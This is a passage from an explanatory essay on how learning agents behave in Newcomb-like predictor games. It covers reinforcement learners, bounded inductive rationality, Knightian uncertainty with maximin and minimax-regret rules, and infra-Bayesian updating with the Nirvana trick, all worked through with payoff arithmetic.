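Whether a predictor tracks acts or reads policies may depend on what it knows about the learner's randomness. Suppose that the learner explores in every tenth round instead of at random. A policy-reading predictor can then tell from the learner's program which rounds are exploratory, and it will forecast two-boxing in those rounds. When the learner two-boxes to explore, it will find a full box only 20% of the time, so it will learn to one-box.

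For programs that do randomise, *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) lists what a predictor would need to foresee every exploratory choice: the source code, the exact state of the machine, which the pseudo-random number generator uses, and any unpredictable input such as a video stream. A predictor with only the source code would know just the probabilities of those choices.

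A record-based predictor can look like a policy-reading one to a learner that considers only the current round. For example, the copying predictor reads the last choice correctly 80% of the time. If the learner keeps one-boxing with probability 0.9, the box is full in 74% of rounds. The learner's current choice doesn't affect whether the box is full this round, so two-boxing is again $1 better.

The learner can avoid this mistake if it treats its last choice as part of its situation and counts future rewards. The game is then an ordinary Markov decision process, in which standard algorithms can learn that one-boxing in this round makes a full box more likely in the next. The learner should then one-box under the same condition as a follower of causal decision theory (CDT).

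### Learning the value of a policy

Another remedy is to keep an average payoff for each policy instead of each act. In the small game with α = 0.8, a learner might compare two policies: one-boxing with probability 0.9 and one-boxing with probability 0.1. The first averages $7.50 a round and the second $3.50, whether the predictor tracks acts or reads policies. Bell and colleagues report that earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems mostly took this approach, and that the learner usually reached the option with the highest EDT value among those it considered.

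They suggest that a program could learn to predict its expected reward from its policy, though they leave open how practical this would be. Learning this is harder than learning the value of two acts because there are many more policies to compare. Aryal and colleagues build on their paper with an infra-Bayesian agent that evaluates policies, but the agent is given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start, so it has nothing to learn in Newcomb's problem.

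*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that simulates the learner to find out what it would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. The learner gains a point if its actual choice is the same and loses one if it is different. It earns the most by ignoring rewards, which is hard to learn from rewards.

### Bounded inductive rationality

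Oesterheld and colleagues propose a standard of rationality for an agent that faces a long sequence of decisions and has limited computing power. The agent considers many hypotheses, each of which pairs a recommended act with a promised reward, such as "one-box, and you will get $7.90". The agent also makes its own estimate of what it will receive in each round.

The standard requires that, in the long run, the agent's estimates not exceed its actual rewards on average. It also requires that if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent keep testing it by taking the actions it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions by a total that keeps growing.

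An auction among the hypotheses can meet this standard. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much therefore lose their wealth. Each hypothesis also receives small allowances that add up without limit over time, so a rejected one can eventually afford another test.

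If an act always pays at least a certain amount when the agent takes it, and the agent can compute that amount, the agent will average at least that much in the limit. Against a perfect predictor, one-boxing in the small game always pays $10 and two-boxing always pays $1. The agent must therefore average at least $10, so the share of rounds in which it two-boxes goes to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues draw this conclusion for Newcomb's problem.

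Similar theorems cover random payoffs and payoffs that are merely too hard to predict. Against an act-tracking predictor with α = 0.8, one-boxing pays $8 on average, so the agent must average at least $8. It can do this only by almost always one-boxing, since two-boxing averages $3. (The theorems use rewards between 0 and 1, but rescaling the dollars changes nothing.)

The theorems also imply that an agent that meets the standard stops losing money to Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller of closed boxes in the long run, because it can always decline to buy and keep what it has. It may lose some money while it learns, and the theorems give no limit on how long that takes.

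When the predictor reads the agent's policy, it matters how the agent tests hypotheses. The auction doesn't need randomness, so a predictor that can run the whole procedure foresees every test. Suppose a hypothesis recommends two-boxing and promises $8.50. The agent gets only $3 on average when it follows this recommendation, so it can reject the hypothesis. If the agent instead tested the hypothesis at random moments the predictor couldn't foresee, and one-boxed the rest of the time, the tests would yield about $9 and the promise would hold. The agent would then have to raise its own estimate to at least $8.50, although no policy averages more than $8 in this game. An agent that tests at such random moments therefore can't both keep one-boxing and meet the standard.

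Oesterheld and colleagues include promises because a learner that just repeats what has worked can be misled by when it tests each option. If it tests a good rule mostly in rounds with little on offer and a bad rule mostly in rounds with a lot on offer, the bad rule may look better. The ε-greedy learner's combined averages have a similar bias because it does much of its two-boxing when most boxes are empty, though in that case the bias happens to increase its earnings.

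### Does the learner follow CDT or EDT?

The act-tracking predictor is the better test because the two theories disagree about it. A simple learner one-boxes when α is above 0.55, as EDT recommends. Oesterheld and colleagues say their agents also generally choose as EDT recommends in simple problems of this kind, although the agents are not built around maximising expected utility.

Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing against a policy-reading predictor, and by the tickle defence, evidential decision theory (EDT) does too if the player knows their own policy. The patient learner, which measures each act's payoff under one policy at a time, behaves like a follower of EDT who knows their policy. The ε-greedy learner with combined averages behaves like a follower of EDT who has forgotten which policy they had in each round.

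Kosoy has suggested that one might classify reinforcement learning as EDT, but then asks what kind of learner, if any, would correspond to CDT. A scientist can test whether one thing causes another by varying the first at random and seeing whether the second changes. A learner that tried this with an act-tracking predictor would find the opaque box full more often when it one-boxed. It would wrongly conclude that one-boxing physically caused the box to be full, when the predictor had filled it before the choice.

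Some learners, however, behave as CDT recommends. In fictitious play, a method game theorists have long studied, a player estimates how often the opponent has made each move and chooses the best reply. In the box game, the player would record how often the closed box had been full, regardless of what they had chosen themselves. That gives an estimate of P(S), the unconditional probability in CDT's formula, so two-boxing is always worth $1 more than one-boxing.

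Learners that minimise regret do the same. Regret is what the best act would have paid minus what the player received. If the box's contents count as fixed, one-boxing has a regret of $1 in every round of the small game and two-boxing has none. The learner therefore takes both boxes even against a perfect predictor, and gets $1 a round instead of $10.

Oesterheld and colleagues use a similar example to argue against regret as a standard of rationality. In their game, the player's expected reward rises from 1/4 to 3/4 as the probability of one-boxing goes from 0 to 1, but expected regret also rises from 0 to 1/4. Minimising expected regret therefore minimises expected reward. A defender of CDT would reply that the regret is real, because at each moment the other act would have brought a higher reward.

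Both methods only partly answer Kosoy's question. They work because their designers specified that the contents of the box would have been the same if the player had chosen differently. The learner doesn't get this assumption from its rewards, and no sequence of rewards could change it.

The source of the rewards also matters. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected utility of the agent's choice. This setup involves two decision theories, the agent's and the overseer's. If the overseer used CDT to score choices in the box game, two-boxing would always score higher by the value of the extra dollar. A learner that maximised its average score would therefore learn to take both boxes, even if an act-tracking predictor made one-boxing far more profitable.

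## A predictor whose accuracy is unknown

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the player is told exactly how accurate the predictor is. Neal instead lets the accuracy lie anywhere in a small interval around the stated figure, because nobody could know a real predictor's accuracy exactly. This doesn't change which choice is better if the whole interval is on one side of the break-even accuracy, which is 0.55 in the small game. If the interval includes 0.55, the choice is harder, because one-boxing is better above 0.55 and two-boxing is better below it.

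Suppose the player knows only that the accuracy is between 0.5 and 0.7 and has no reason to think any value in that range is more likely than another. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who insisted that uncertainty is "radically distinct" from risk. According to *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, it exists when people can't assign probabilities to the outcomes they can imagine.

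People treat known and unknown probabilities differently. Daniel Ellsberg noticed that they would rather bet on a draw from an urn with a known mix of black and white balls than from one with an unknown mix, whichever colour they have to bet on. The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) reports that later experiments confirmed this. No single probability of drawing black from the unknown urn explains the preference, since anyone who thinks black is unlikely should want to bet on white.

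### Three rules for the same range

This example uses the small game and the policy-reading predictor of Aryal and colleagues, whose own agent knows α exactly. With their formula for the chance of a full box, a player who one-boxes with probability p has an expected payoff of

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

The unknown range and the arithmetic that follows are an addition to their example.

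For any given p, the payoff is linear in α, so its minimum is always at one end of the range. The payoff is 6 − p at α = 0.5 and 4 + 3p at α = 0.7.

A player who maximizes expected value with a uniform prior treats every accuracy in the range as equally likely. The average accuracy is then 0.6, so the expected payoff is 5 + p. The best policy is p = 1, which is worth $6.

Under maximin, the player chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected payoff, which here is the lower of 6 − p and 4 + 3p. The first falls as p rises and the second increases, so their minimum is highest where they are equal, at p = 1/2. The expected payoff there is $5.50 at every accuracy, because α drops out of the formula. Higher accuracy raises the expected payoff from one-boxing and lowers it from two-boxing, and these effects cancel in an even mix.

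*Minimax regret* picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret here is what the best policy for the true accuracy would have earned, minus what the player's policy earns. At α = 0.5 the best policy is to two-box for $6, so the regret is p. At α = 0.7 it is to one-box for $7, so the regret is 3(1 − p). The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 3/4, where the regret is at most $0.75 a round.

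| Policy | Payoff at α = 0.5 | Payoff at α = 0.6 | Payoff at α = 0.7 | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | $6.00 | $5.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| p = 1/2 (maximin) | $5.50 | $5.50 | $5.50 | $5.50 | $1.50 |
| p = 3/4 (minimax regret) | $5.25 | $5.75 | $6.25 | $5.25 | $0.75 |
| p = 1 (uniform prior) | $5.00 | $6.00 | $7.00 | $5.00 | $1.00 |

The maximin policy depends on where the range lies. If it runs from 0.6 to 0.8, one-boxing is better throughout, so maximin gives p = 1 and guarantees $6. If it runs from 0.5 to 0.54, maximin gives p = 0 and guarantees $5.60. If the range extends to both sides of 0.55, maximin gives p = 1/2, even when most of the range is on one side.

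This means that a small change in the range can abruptly change the maximin player's choice. They always one-box if the range is 0.551 to 0.9, but toss a coin if it is 0.549 to 0.9. The coin toss raises their guarantee from $5.49 to $5.50 but costs them $3.50 a round if the accuracy turns out to be 0.9. Under minimax regret, the probability of one-boxing changes gradually. For a range from a to b that includes 0.55, it is p = (b − 0.55)/(b − a), or about 0.997 for the range from 0.549 to 0.9.

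The contrast is greater with the standard prizes. For accuracies between 0.5 and 0.7, maximin again gives p = 1/2, which guarantees an expected payoff of $500,500. Always one-boxing guarantees an expected $500,000 and could yield up to $700,000. Maximin therefore raises the guaranteed expected payoff by $500 but gives up as much as $199,500.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends two-boxing whatever the accuracy. Evidential decision theory (EDT) needs a probability that the forecast is right. With a uniform prior that probability is 0.6, so EDT recommends one-boxing unless the player's self-knowledge already settles what the predictor saw. Neither theory would recommend maximin's even mix. The mix also takes some resolve to follow, since a player whose coin lands on "one box" could still gain another dollar by taking both.

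In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, the economist Truman Bewley proposed a different rule for Knightian uncertainty, the "inertia assumption". A person keeps to the status quo unless they prefer an alternative, and they prefer an uncertain alternative only if it has a positive expected value on every distribution they take seriously. In the box game, no value of p is better than another at every accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7, so habitual one-boxers and habitual two-boxers would both keep to their usual choice.

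### What the rounds can teach

If the predictor's accuracy is the same in every round, a record of past rounds can narrow the range of plausible accuracies. How quickly the range narrows depends on the player's own policy.

A player who always one-boxes finds a full box with probability α, so the share of full boxes is an estimate of the accuracy. After 1,000 rounds at α = 0.6, they should have found about 600 full boxes, give or take 30. That suggests an accuracy between 0.57 and 0.63. The whole range is above break-even, so one-boxing would now be the maximin choice. If the player instead one-boxes with probability p = 3/4, the chance of a full box is 0.25 + 0.5α. This is only half as sensitive to the accuracy, so the player needs about four times as many rounds to estimate the accuracy as precisely.

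With p = 1/2, the player learns nothing about the accuracy, because the closed box is full half the time regardless of the accuracy or whether the coin told the player to take one box or both. Even after a million rounds, the possible accuracies would still range from 0.5 to 0.7. If the true accuracy is 0.7, the player earns an average of $5.50 a round forever instead of the $7 they could have had.

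An act-tracking predictor gives the same expected payoff for each p, so maximin again recommends an even mix. But its forecast follows the result of the coin flip, so the player can estimate its accuracy by counting how often the box's contents match the choice.

Against a policy-reading predictor, the player can get the same guarantee and also estimate the predictor's accuracy by taking one box in odd rounds and both in even rounds, with no randomness. Each pair of rounds then pays 10α + (11 − 10α) = $11 on average, or $5.50 a round, at any fixed accuracy α. Because each choice is definite, the player can count how often the predictor is right and, after enough rounds, switch to the act that the record favours. If their test is equally likely to favour either act when the accuracy is exactly 0.55, their expected payoff never falls below $5.50 a round, and it exceeds this at every other accuracy.

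Maximin doesn't require the player to choose this better plan, even when they compare plans for the whole game. At an accuracy of 0.55 every plan earns $5.50 a round, so no plan can guarantee more than tossing a coin every round. A sensible player would add a tie-breaking rule, such as never choosing a plan when another does at least as well at every possible accuracy and better at some.

#### When the accuracy can change

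Now suppose the accuracy can vary from round to round between 0.5 and 0.7, and the player doesn't know how it changes. Past results are then not a reliable guide to the next round. Alternating is no longer safe, because the accuracy might be 0.5 whenever the player one-boxes and 0.7 whenever they two-box, in which case they would average $4.50. Tossing a coin still earns $5.50 on average, as long as the accuracy doesn't depend on how the coin lands.

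Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, draw the same distinction with urns. Each urn holds five balls. A coin toss determines the colour of one, and the other four include at least one black and one white, so the player knows nothing about the remaining two. In one version, the player always draws from the same urn, putting the ball back each time. In another, the ball decided by the coin stays the same, but a new administrator replaces the other four before every draw, without knowing what earlier administrators did.

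Before any draws, the two versions look alike. After one black ball from each, Epstein and Schneider think it natural to prefer a bet on black from the unchanging urn, since the next administrator may have put more white balls in the other. In the long run, the player can learn the mix in the unchanging urn and should be as willing to bet on it as on an urn with known odds. With changing urns, the player can learn only the colour of the coin-toss ball. In their model, the agent tries to learn the features that stay constant, but not the poorly understood ones that vary. The agent's range of probabilities can shrink with experience and widen after a surprise.

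*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies this kind of learning in gambling games with several options. It gives an algorithm for these games and proves upper and lower bounds on its regret. The published version uses a zero-sum game, in which an opponent gains whatever the learner loses, to represent the uncertainty that no amount of data can remove.

#### How a range gets narrower

Even when the accuracy is fixed, the player needs an extra rule to narrow the range. A record of 600 full boxes in 1,000 rounds is very unlikely at an accuracy of 0.5, but it isn't impossible. If the player admits every probability distribution over the range, including one that assigns probability 1 to an accuracy of 0.5, Bayes' rule leaves that distribution unchanged after any record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* calls this belief inertia. Some philosophers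 conclude that nobody should start from complete ignorance. Another suggestion is to discard any distribution that made the observed results extremely unlikely.

Epstein and Schneider's model discards implausible starting beliefs in this way. Heyen (2014) shows that this can make a player prefer a bet on an ambiguous urn to the same bet on an urn with known odds, although the model was meant to produce the opposite preference. He offers two modifications that avoid the anomaly. The player in the box game faces a smaller version of the problem, because they must decide how unlikely a record has to be under a given accuracy before they rule that accuracy out. A stricter standard may keep them tossing coins for hundreds of rounds longer.

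### Two experiments on the price of caution

Aryal and colleagues tested an infra-Bayesian agent in two games without a predictor. Infra-Bayesian here means that the agent can treat some uncertainties as ordinary probabilities and others as sets of possibilities, and that it judges each policy by the possibility in which that policy does worst.

The simpler game has two slot-machine arms that pay 1 or nothing. Arm 1 pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism chooses both probabilities again each round, perhaps to fool the agent. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, because it guarantees an average of at least 0.4, while arm 1 guarantees only 0.3. It does this even if arm 1 has been paying more, because an adversary could have made arm 1 look attractive.

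The agent had a lower worst-case regret than the Bayesian agent. Its regret can reach 0.3 a round if arm 1 pays at 0.7 and arm 2 at 0.4, while an agent that always pulls arm 1 can have a regret of 0.5. But this is weak evidence against Bayesian methods, because the experimenters gave the Bayesian agents priors that put all their probability on one corner of the permitted region. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2. A minimax-regret agent would instead mix the arms, pulling arm 2 with probability 5/8, which lowers its largest expected regret to about 0.19.

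The other game tests caution where it might matter more. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If the world is risky, the arm that looks better sometimes loses the agent 1,000. A safe world has no such losses. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which, but doesn't assign one to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents do, using either the right probability or a badly wrong one.

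| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian who expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian who expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% risky | Bayesian who expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

These Bayesians always pull the arm that currently looks best. The misinformed one hardly did better when it explored by Thompson sampling, which means acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs. Its median regret was then 595.2.

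The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which the trap goes off 1% of the time. In such runs, pulling the trap arm is 9.6 worse on average than pulling the other arm. The misinformed Bayesian's median equals the average loss from between 63 and 64 pulls of the trap arm, about what one would expect if it kept pulling that arm until the first catastrophe and then stopped. The infra-Bayesian agent's median equals the average loss from a single pull.

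In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 is equivalent to choosing the worse arm 99 times out of 100, with a regret of 0.4 each time. The agent seems to identify the better arm very quickly and then avoid it in case it is the trap.

In the risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian with the right prior, but it did 600 better than one with the wrong prior. In the safe worlds, its caution lost it about 39. If these medians are a fair guide to averages, it does better than a Bayesian who expects 1% risk when the true share of risky worlds is above about 6%. So the experiment supports the worst-case rule for someone who suspects that they could be underestimating the risk by that much. This result also depends on the trap's loss, which the designers set at 1,000, and the same caution would have looked unwise with a loss of 20.

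### The case for worst-case rules, and the case against

Defenders of worst-case rules can argue that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a coin that has come up heads in about half of 100 tosses with a coin that nobody has tossed. A Bayesian may give heads a probability of 0.5 in both cases, although the first figure is based on far more evidence. A set of probabilities can express this difference. It can also describe a process whose frequencies stay within limits but never settle on one value, as might happen with a predictor's accuracy.

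A uniform prior isn't a neutral way to express ignorance, either. Spreading probability evenly over accuracies from 0.5 to 0.7 gives an average of 0.6, and the player one-boxes. But the player might be equally ignorant about the order of magnitude of the predictor's edge over chance. Spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of that edge, from 0.1 to 20 percentage points, gives an average accuracy of about 0.54, and the player two-boxes. Maximin doesn't require a choice of scale, and it gives a guarantee that holds for any accuracy in the range.

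That maximin guarantee protects the player against an unfavourable accuracy, but not against ordinary bad luck. With p = 1/2, the box-game player gets nothing in a quarter of the rounds, while a two-boxer always gets at least $1. The blog post *Knightian Uncertainty* illustrates the point with a game in which the player faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and opens one of its two drawers. In the worse box, drawer B pays $2, while drawer A loses $1,000 99% of the time but has a rare prize large enough to give it the higher expected value. In the better box, drawer B pays $10. A maximin player assumes they have the worse box and opens drawer A. According to the post, someone who wants to avoid ruin should give it a suitably low utility and then maximise expected utility.

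The post also objects that a maximin player must play defensively forever, even if the world turns out to be favorable. This is unfair to a maximin player who can narrow the range of possibilities, but it fits the player who tosses a coin in the box game fairly well.

Worst-case rules can also lead to bad combinations of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which someone is offered two bets in turn on the same coin of unknown bias. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Each has a worst case of −10, so a player who applies maximin to each offer separately refuses both and misses the guaranteed gain of 5 from accepting both. The alternating plan in the box game has the same structure. A round of one-boxing might be worth only $5 and a round of two-boxing only $4, but at a fixed accuracy the pair is always worth $11. A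 maximin player who judges the whole plan at once avoids the mistake.

The economist Christopher Sims gives this kind of inconsistency more weight. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), he points out that a person who applies maximin afresh to each set of options can accept a Dutch book, and he sees no reason to recommend deliberate violations of the sure-thing principle. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, argue that treating Ellsberg's pattern of choices as rational leads to behaviour that most economists would think absurd, such as avoiding information or responding to sunk costs. Nehring (2016) has a related complaint, that the usual models give little basis for telling a reasoned response to ambiguity from an arbitrary one.

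Minimax regret escapes some of these criticisms, since in the box game it stays close to one-boxing when one-boxing is better over most of the range. But it can be affected by options nobody takes. Suppose the player may instead accept a side contract worth $7 if the accuracy is 0.5, with the value falling steadily to zero at 0.7. The contract raises the regret at 0.5 from p to 1 + p, and the minimax-regret policy moves from p = 3/4 to p = 1/2, even though the player never uses the contract. One could defend this by arguing that regret should be measured against the best available option, but it's an odd reason to change how often one takes a box.

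#### Does the range do the work of a prior?

Sims accepts maximin as a shortcut for constructing a prior, but the decision-maker should then check whether they believe that prior. Kuester and Wieland (2005) make such a check in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*. They find that the policy with the best worst case across four economic models lowers expected performance only moderately, and that the prior that would justify this policy puts heavy weight on one of the four models.

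In the box game, an even mix maximises expected payoff only under a prior whose average accuracy is exactly 0.55, the break-even point. The maximin player therefore acts like someone with such a prior. They may have no reason to hold it, and they would act the same way if the accuracy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.99.

A defender can correctly reply that the player doesn't hold this belief and that stating a range requires less knowledge than stating a full prior, but the choice of range can still do harm. Sims warns that analysts tend to be cautious about a narrow, technically convenient set of possibilities while making strong assumptions about everything else. The box game example has this problem because it relies on the assumption that the predictor is equally good with one-boxers and two-boxers.

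Suppose instead that the predictor's accuracy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, separately for one-boxers and two-boxers. The worst case is now an accuracy of 0.5 for one-boxing and 0.7 for two-boxing, so the player's expected payoff is 5p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + p. Maximin gives p = 1 and guarantees $5, while the coin-tosser's guarantee drops to $4.50. The uniform prior still gives p = 1 and minimax regret still gives p = 3/4, so only maximin, the rule meant to be robust, gives a different answer than before.

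## An infra-Bayesian player with closed boxes

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, extends worst-case reasoning to learners that may be unable to describe their predictor at all. A player who is unsure only of the predictor's accuracy still knows a great deal about the game.

### Why a learner may have no model of its predictor

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each assigning probabilities to what the learner might observe. The usual guarantees assume that one of these hypotheses is true. In an interview with Filan, host of a podcast on AI safety research, Kosoy explains why the true hypothesis may be missing when the world contains a predictor.

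Part of the trouble is that a complete model of the world would include the forecast of the learner's own choice. The learner could look up the forecast and do the opposite, which would make the model false. The learner also has to work with all its hypotheses, so each must take less computing than the learner as a whole. A predictor that forecasts by running the learner needs at least as much computing as the learner does, so a full description of that predictor takes too much computing to be one of the hypotheses.

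This doesn't apply to every predictor, since one that copies the player's last choice is easy to model. A program can also contain a description of itself, as programs that print their own code have long shown. The argument about the computation required seems the stronger of the two, at least for predictors that work by simulation.

A learner can go badly wrong if the true hypothesis is missing from its list. Suppose the world consists of two bits, and the learner has hypotheses for 00, 01 and 10 but none for 11. If the world is 11, the learner sees that the first bit is 1 and becomes certain that the second is 0. Similarly, in the box game, if every hypothesis gives the closed box a fixed chance of being full, whatever the player's policy, then two-boxing looks $1,000 better under all of them, and no record of past rounds can change that.

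### Hypotheses that leave things open

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Kosoy gave Filan the example of a world that is an endless sequence of bits. A learner might suspect that every second bit is 0 and have no idea about the rest. Its hypothesis is then the set of all distributions that give those zeros probability 1, whatever they imply about the other bits. A Bayesian would have to add some guess about the other bits, such as that they are fair coin tosses. That guess may be false, and the process that generates those bits may be too complex for the learner to compute.

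These sets are convex, meaning they contain every mixture of their members. Adding the mixtures doesn't change the worst case, because the expected payoff under a mixture lies between the expected payoffs under its component distributions.

The learner judges a policy under each hypothesis by the member of the set on which the policy does worst (the maximin rule). It then averages these worst-case values, weighted by the ordinary probabilities it assigns to the hypotheses. The learner therefore need not spend its life preparing for a stroke in the next few seconds, a common worry about worst-case reasoners, because most of the probability can go to hypotheses that put a low limit on the chance of a stroke. If 5% goes to a hypothesis on which anything could happen, every policy has the same worst case under that hypothesis. It therefore lowers every policy's value by the same amount, and the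 choice depends on the other 95%.

In return, the learner can have a guarantee that doesn't require an exact model. If the real world has one of the properties on the learner's list, and the learner can learn properties of that kind, it will eventually earn at least what that property guarantees. If the property is that every second bit is 0, those bits must actually be 0, but the others can take any values.

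### Keeping the value of what did not happen

Sets of distributions are enough for a player who chooses a whole policy at the start and sticks to it, but they cause problems for a player who updates along the way. In this example, the player receives a fixed sum if a fair coin lands tails and chooses to go left or right if it lands heads. The player is in either world A or world B and has no probabilities for which.

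| | Tails | Heads, then left | Heads, then right |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | $10 | $2 | $4 |
| World B | $0 | $6 | $4 |

Before the toss, planning to go left is worth $6 in world A (half of $10 plus half of $2) and $3 in world B. Planning to go right is worth $7 in world A and $2 in world B. A maximin player therefore plans to go left, which guarantees an expected payoff of at least $3. Going left is a hedge because it pays best in the world where tails pays nothing.

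Now the coin lands heads. The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to each world separately and ignore the tails outcome. Going left is then worth $2 at worst and going right is worth $4, so the player goes right. The player has abandoned the plan even though nothing surprising has happened. A player who foresaw this would pay up to $1 before the toss to be bound to the plan.

Infra-Bayesianism avoids the reversal by replacing probability distributions with affine measures. An affine measure multiplies a distribution μ by a scale λ and adds an offset b. If f is the payoff, its value under the affine measure is

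λ × E_μ[f] + b

where E_μ[f] is the ordinary expected payoff. An infradistribution is a set of affine measures, and the value of a policy is the lowest value that any of them gives it. An ordinary distribution is the case λ = 1 and b = 0.

When the player observes something, they update each affine measure. They multiply its scale by the probability it gave to the observation, and they add to its offset the probability of the ruled-out branches times the expected payoff in them. After heads, both worlds have a scale of 0.5. World A has an offset of $5, because it had a 0.5 chance of tails, which would have paid $10, and world B has an offset of zero.

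| Choice after heads | World A | World B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 × $2 + $5 = $6 | 0.5 × $6 + $0 = $3 | $3 |
| Right | 0.5 × $4 + $5 = $7 | 0.5 × $4 + $0 = $2 | $2 |

These figures are the same as before the toss, so the player still goes left. The last step rescales the values so that a guaranteed payoff of $0 is worth $0 and a guaranteed payoff of $1 is worth $1. Here, rescaling doubles every value, which leaves their order unchanged.

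The scale matters when the observation was more likely in some worlds than in others. Suppose heads had a probability of 50% in world A and 1% in world B. After heads, the player should pay less attention to world B. Shrinking the scales without adding offsets would make the player pay more attention to it, because every payoff in world B would be multiplied by 0.01 and world B would nearly always be the worst case. The offset adds back the value of world B's tails branch, which had 99% of the probability.

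Kosoy prefers to describe an infradistribution as a rule that gives a value to every possible payoff function. Under an ordinary distribution, an even blend of two bets is worth the average of their separate values, but under an infradistribution it can be worth more. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia describes two opposite bets on a coin of unknown bias. Each has a worst case of −10, but taking half of each guarantees a gain of 2.5.

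A Bayesian can update without knowing the payoffs, but an infra-Bayesian has to know them, along with what it would have done in the branches that did not occur. Someone might also ask why a player who has seen heads should care about tails. Defenders of the theory answer that one could just as well ask why today's beliefs should follow from yesterday's by Bayes' rule. They add that guarantees for learners are stated from the point of view of the start, so a learner that drops its plans halfway may lose the guarantee. I find this persuasive as advice to someone designing a learner. I find it less persuasive as an answer to a player already standing in front of the left and right doors, for the same reason that a two-boxer may not be moved by hearing that they would have committed to one-boxing before the forecast.

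If the set contains only one distribution, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues used this fact to check their program on two-armed slot machines. With one affine measure, the program matched an ordinary Bayesian learner exactly in all four settings they tried. They keep the computation manageable by storing only the corners of each set, since the worst case is always at a corner and the update creates no new corners.

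### Writing the predictor into a hypothesis

A learner's hypotheses normally describe what it will observe after each act. Such a description has no obvious place for the claim that someone has foreseen the learner's policy. Kosoy solves this by leaving open which policy the predictor foresaw. With a perfect predictor and the standard prizes, the hypothesis contains one environment in which the predictor expected one-boxing, so the closed box is full, and another in which it expected two-boxing, so the box is empty. Both are ordinary environments that the learner can easily compute.

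This set alone leads to two-boxing, because the worst case is $1,000 for two-boxing and nothing for one-boxing. The set still allows the predictor to be wrong, so a pessimist who one-boxes will expect the box to be empty.

The original remedy was to assume that a player who acts against the forecast receives an unlimited reward. Kosoy and Appel call this the Nirvana trick.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing | Worst case |
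|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | Unlimited | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxing | Unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The player judges each policy by its worst case. Because a wrong forecast would bring an unlimited reward, the worst case is the one in which the forecast matches the policy. The player therefore compares a million dollars for one-boxing with a thousand for two-boxing, and one-boxes. As Kosoy points out to Filan, the player's experience never contradicts the fiction of an unlimited reward, because a perfect predictor never makes a wrong forecast.

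The reward doesn't need to be unlimited in this game. Any amount above $1,000 makes one-boxing better, and $1 million is enough to give both policies their correct values. Other games need a larger reward. If the player would have only a tiny chance of proving the predictor wrong, or would do so only in the distant future, a modest reward might not outweigh the player's losses from a false forecast in the meantime.

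The trick also fails if the player can randomise. A player who tosses a coin has some chance of contradicting either forecast, and any chance of an unlimited reward has unlimited expected value, so tossing a coin would look better than one-boxing. The theory therefore considers only policies that fix a definite act in every situation. A player who wants to randomise must consult a device, which counts as part of the environment and which the predictor may or may not be able to read.

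#### Deleting the mismatch

A later version of the theory does without the reward. It uses contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their total can be less than 1. The missing part represents the probability of a contradiction. When the player does something that the predicted policy rules out, the probability of that course of events disappears from the total.

A supracontribution is a closed, convex set of contributions that includes the contribution that is zero everywhere and every contribution smaller than one already in the set. In this version the player minimises a loss between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is the highest expected loss in the set. Suppose the best possible payoff, $1,001,000, has a loss of 0 and a payoff of $0 has a loss of 1. When the forecast matches the choice, one-boxing then has a loss of about 0.001 and two-boxing about 0.999.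 A mismatch has zero probability, so its expected loss is 0 and it is again never the worst case.

Kosoy told Filan that the unlimited reward started as an ad hoc idea but turned out to have a better justification. The player judges a set of possibilities by the lowest value in it. If a contradiction corresponds to an empty set of possibilities, its value is infinite, because mathematicians by convention take the minimum of an empty set to be infinite.

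### A predictor that is right nine times in ten

With a fallible predictor, the player will sometimes see a wrong forecast, so the hypothesis can't treat every wrong forecast as impossible. If it assigned an unlimited reward to each one, a 10% error rate would make both policies infinitely valuable, and the player couldn't rank them.

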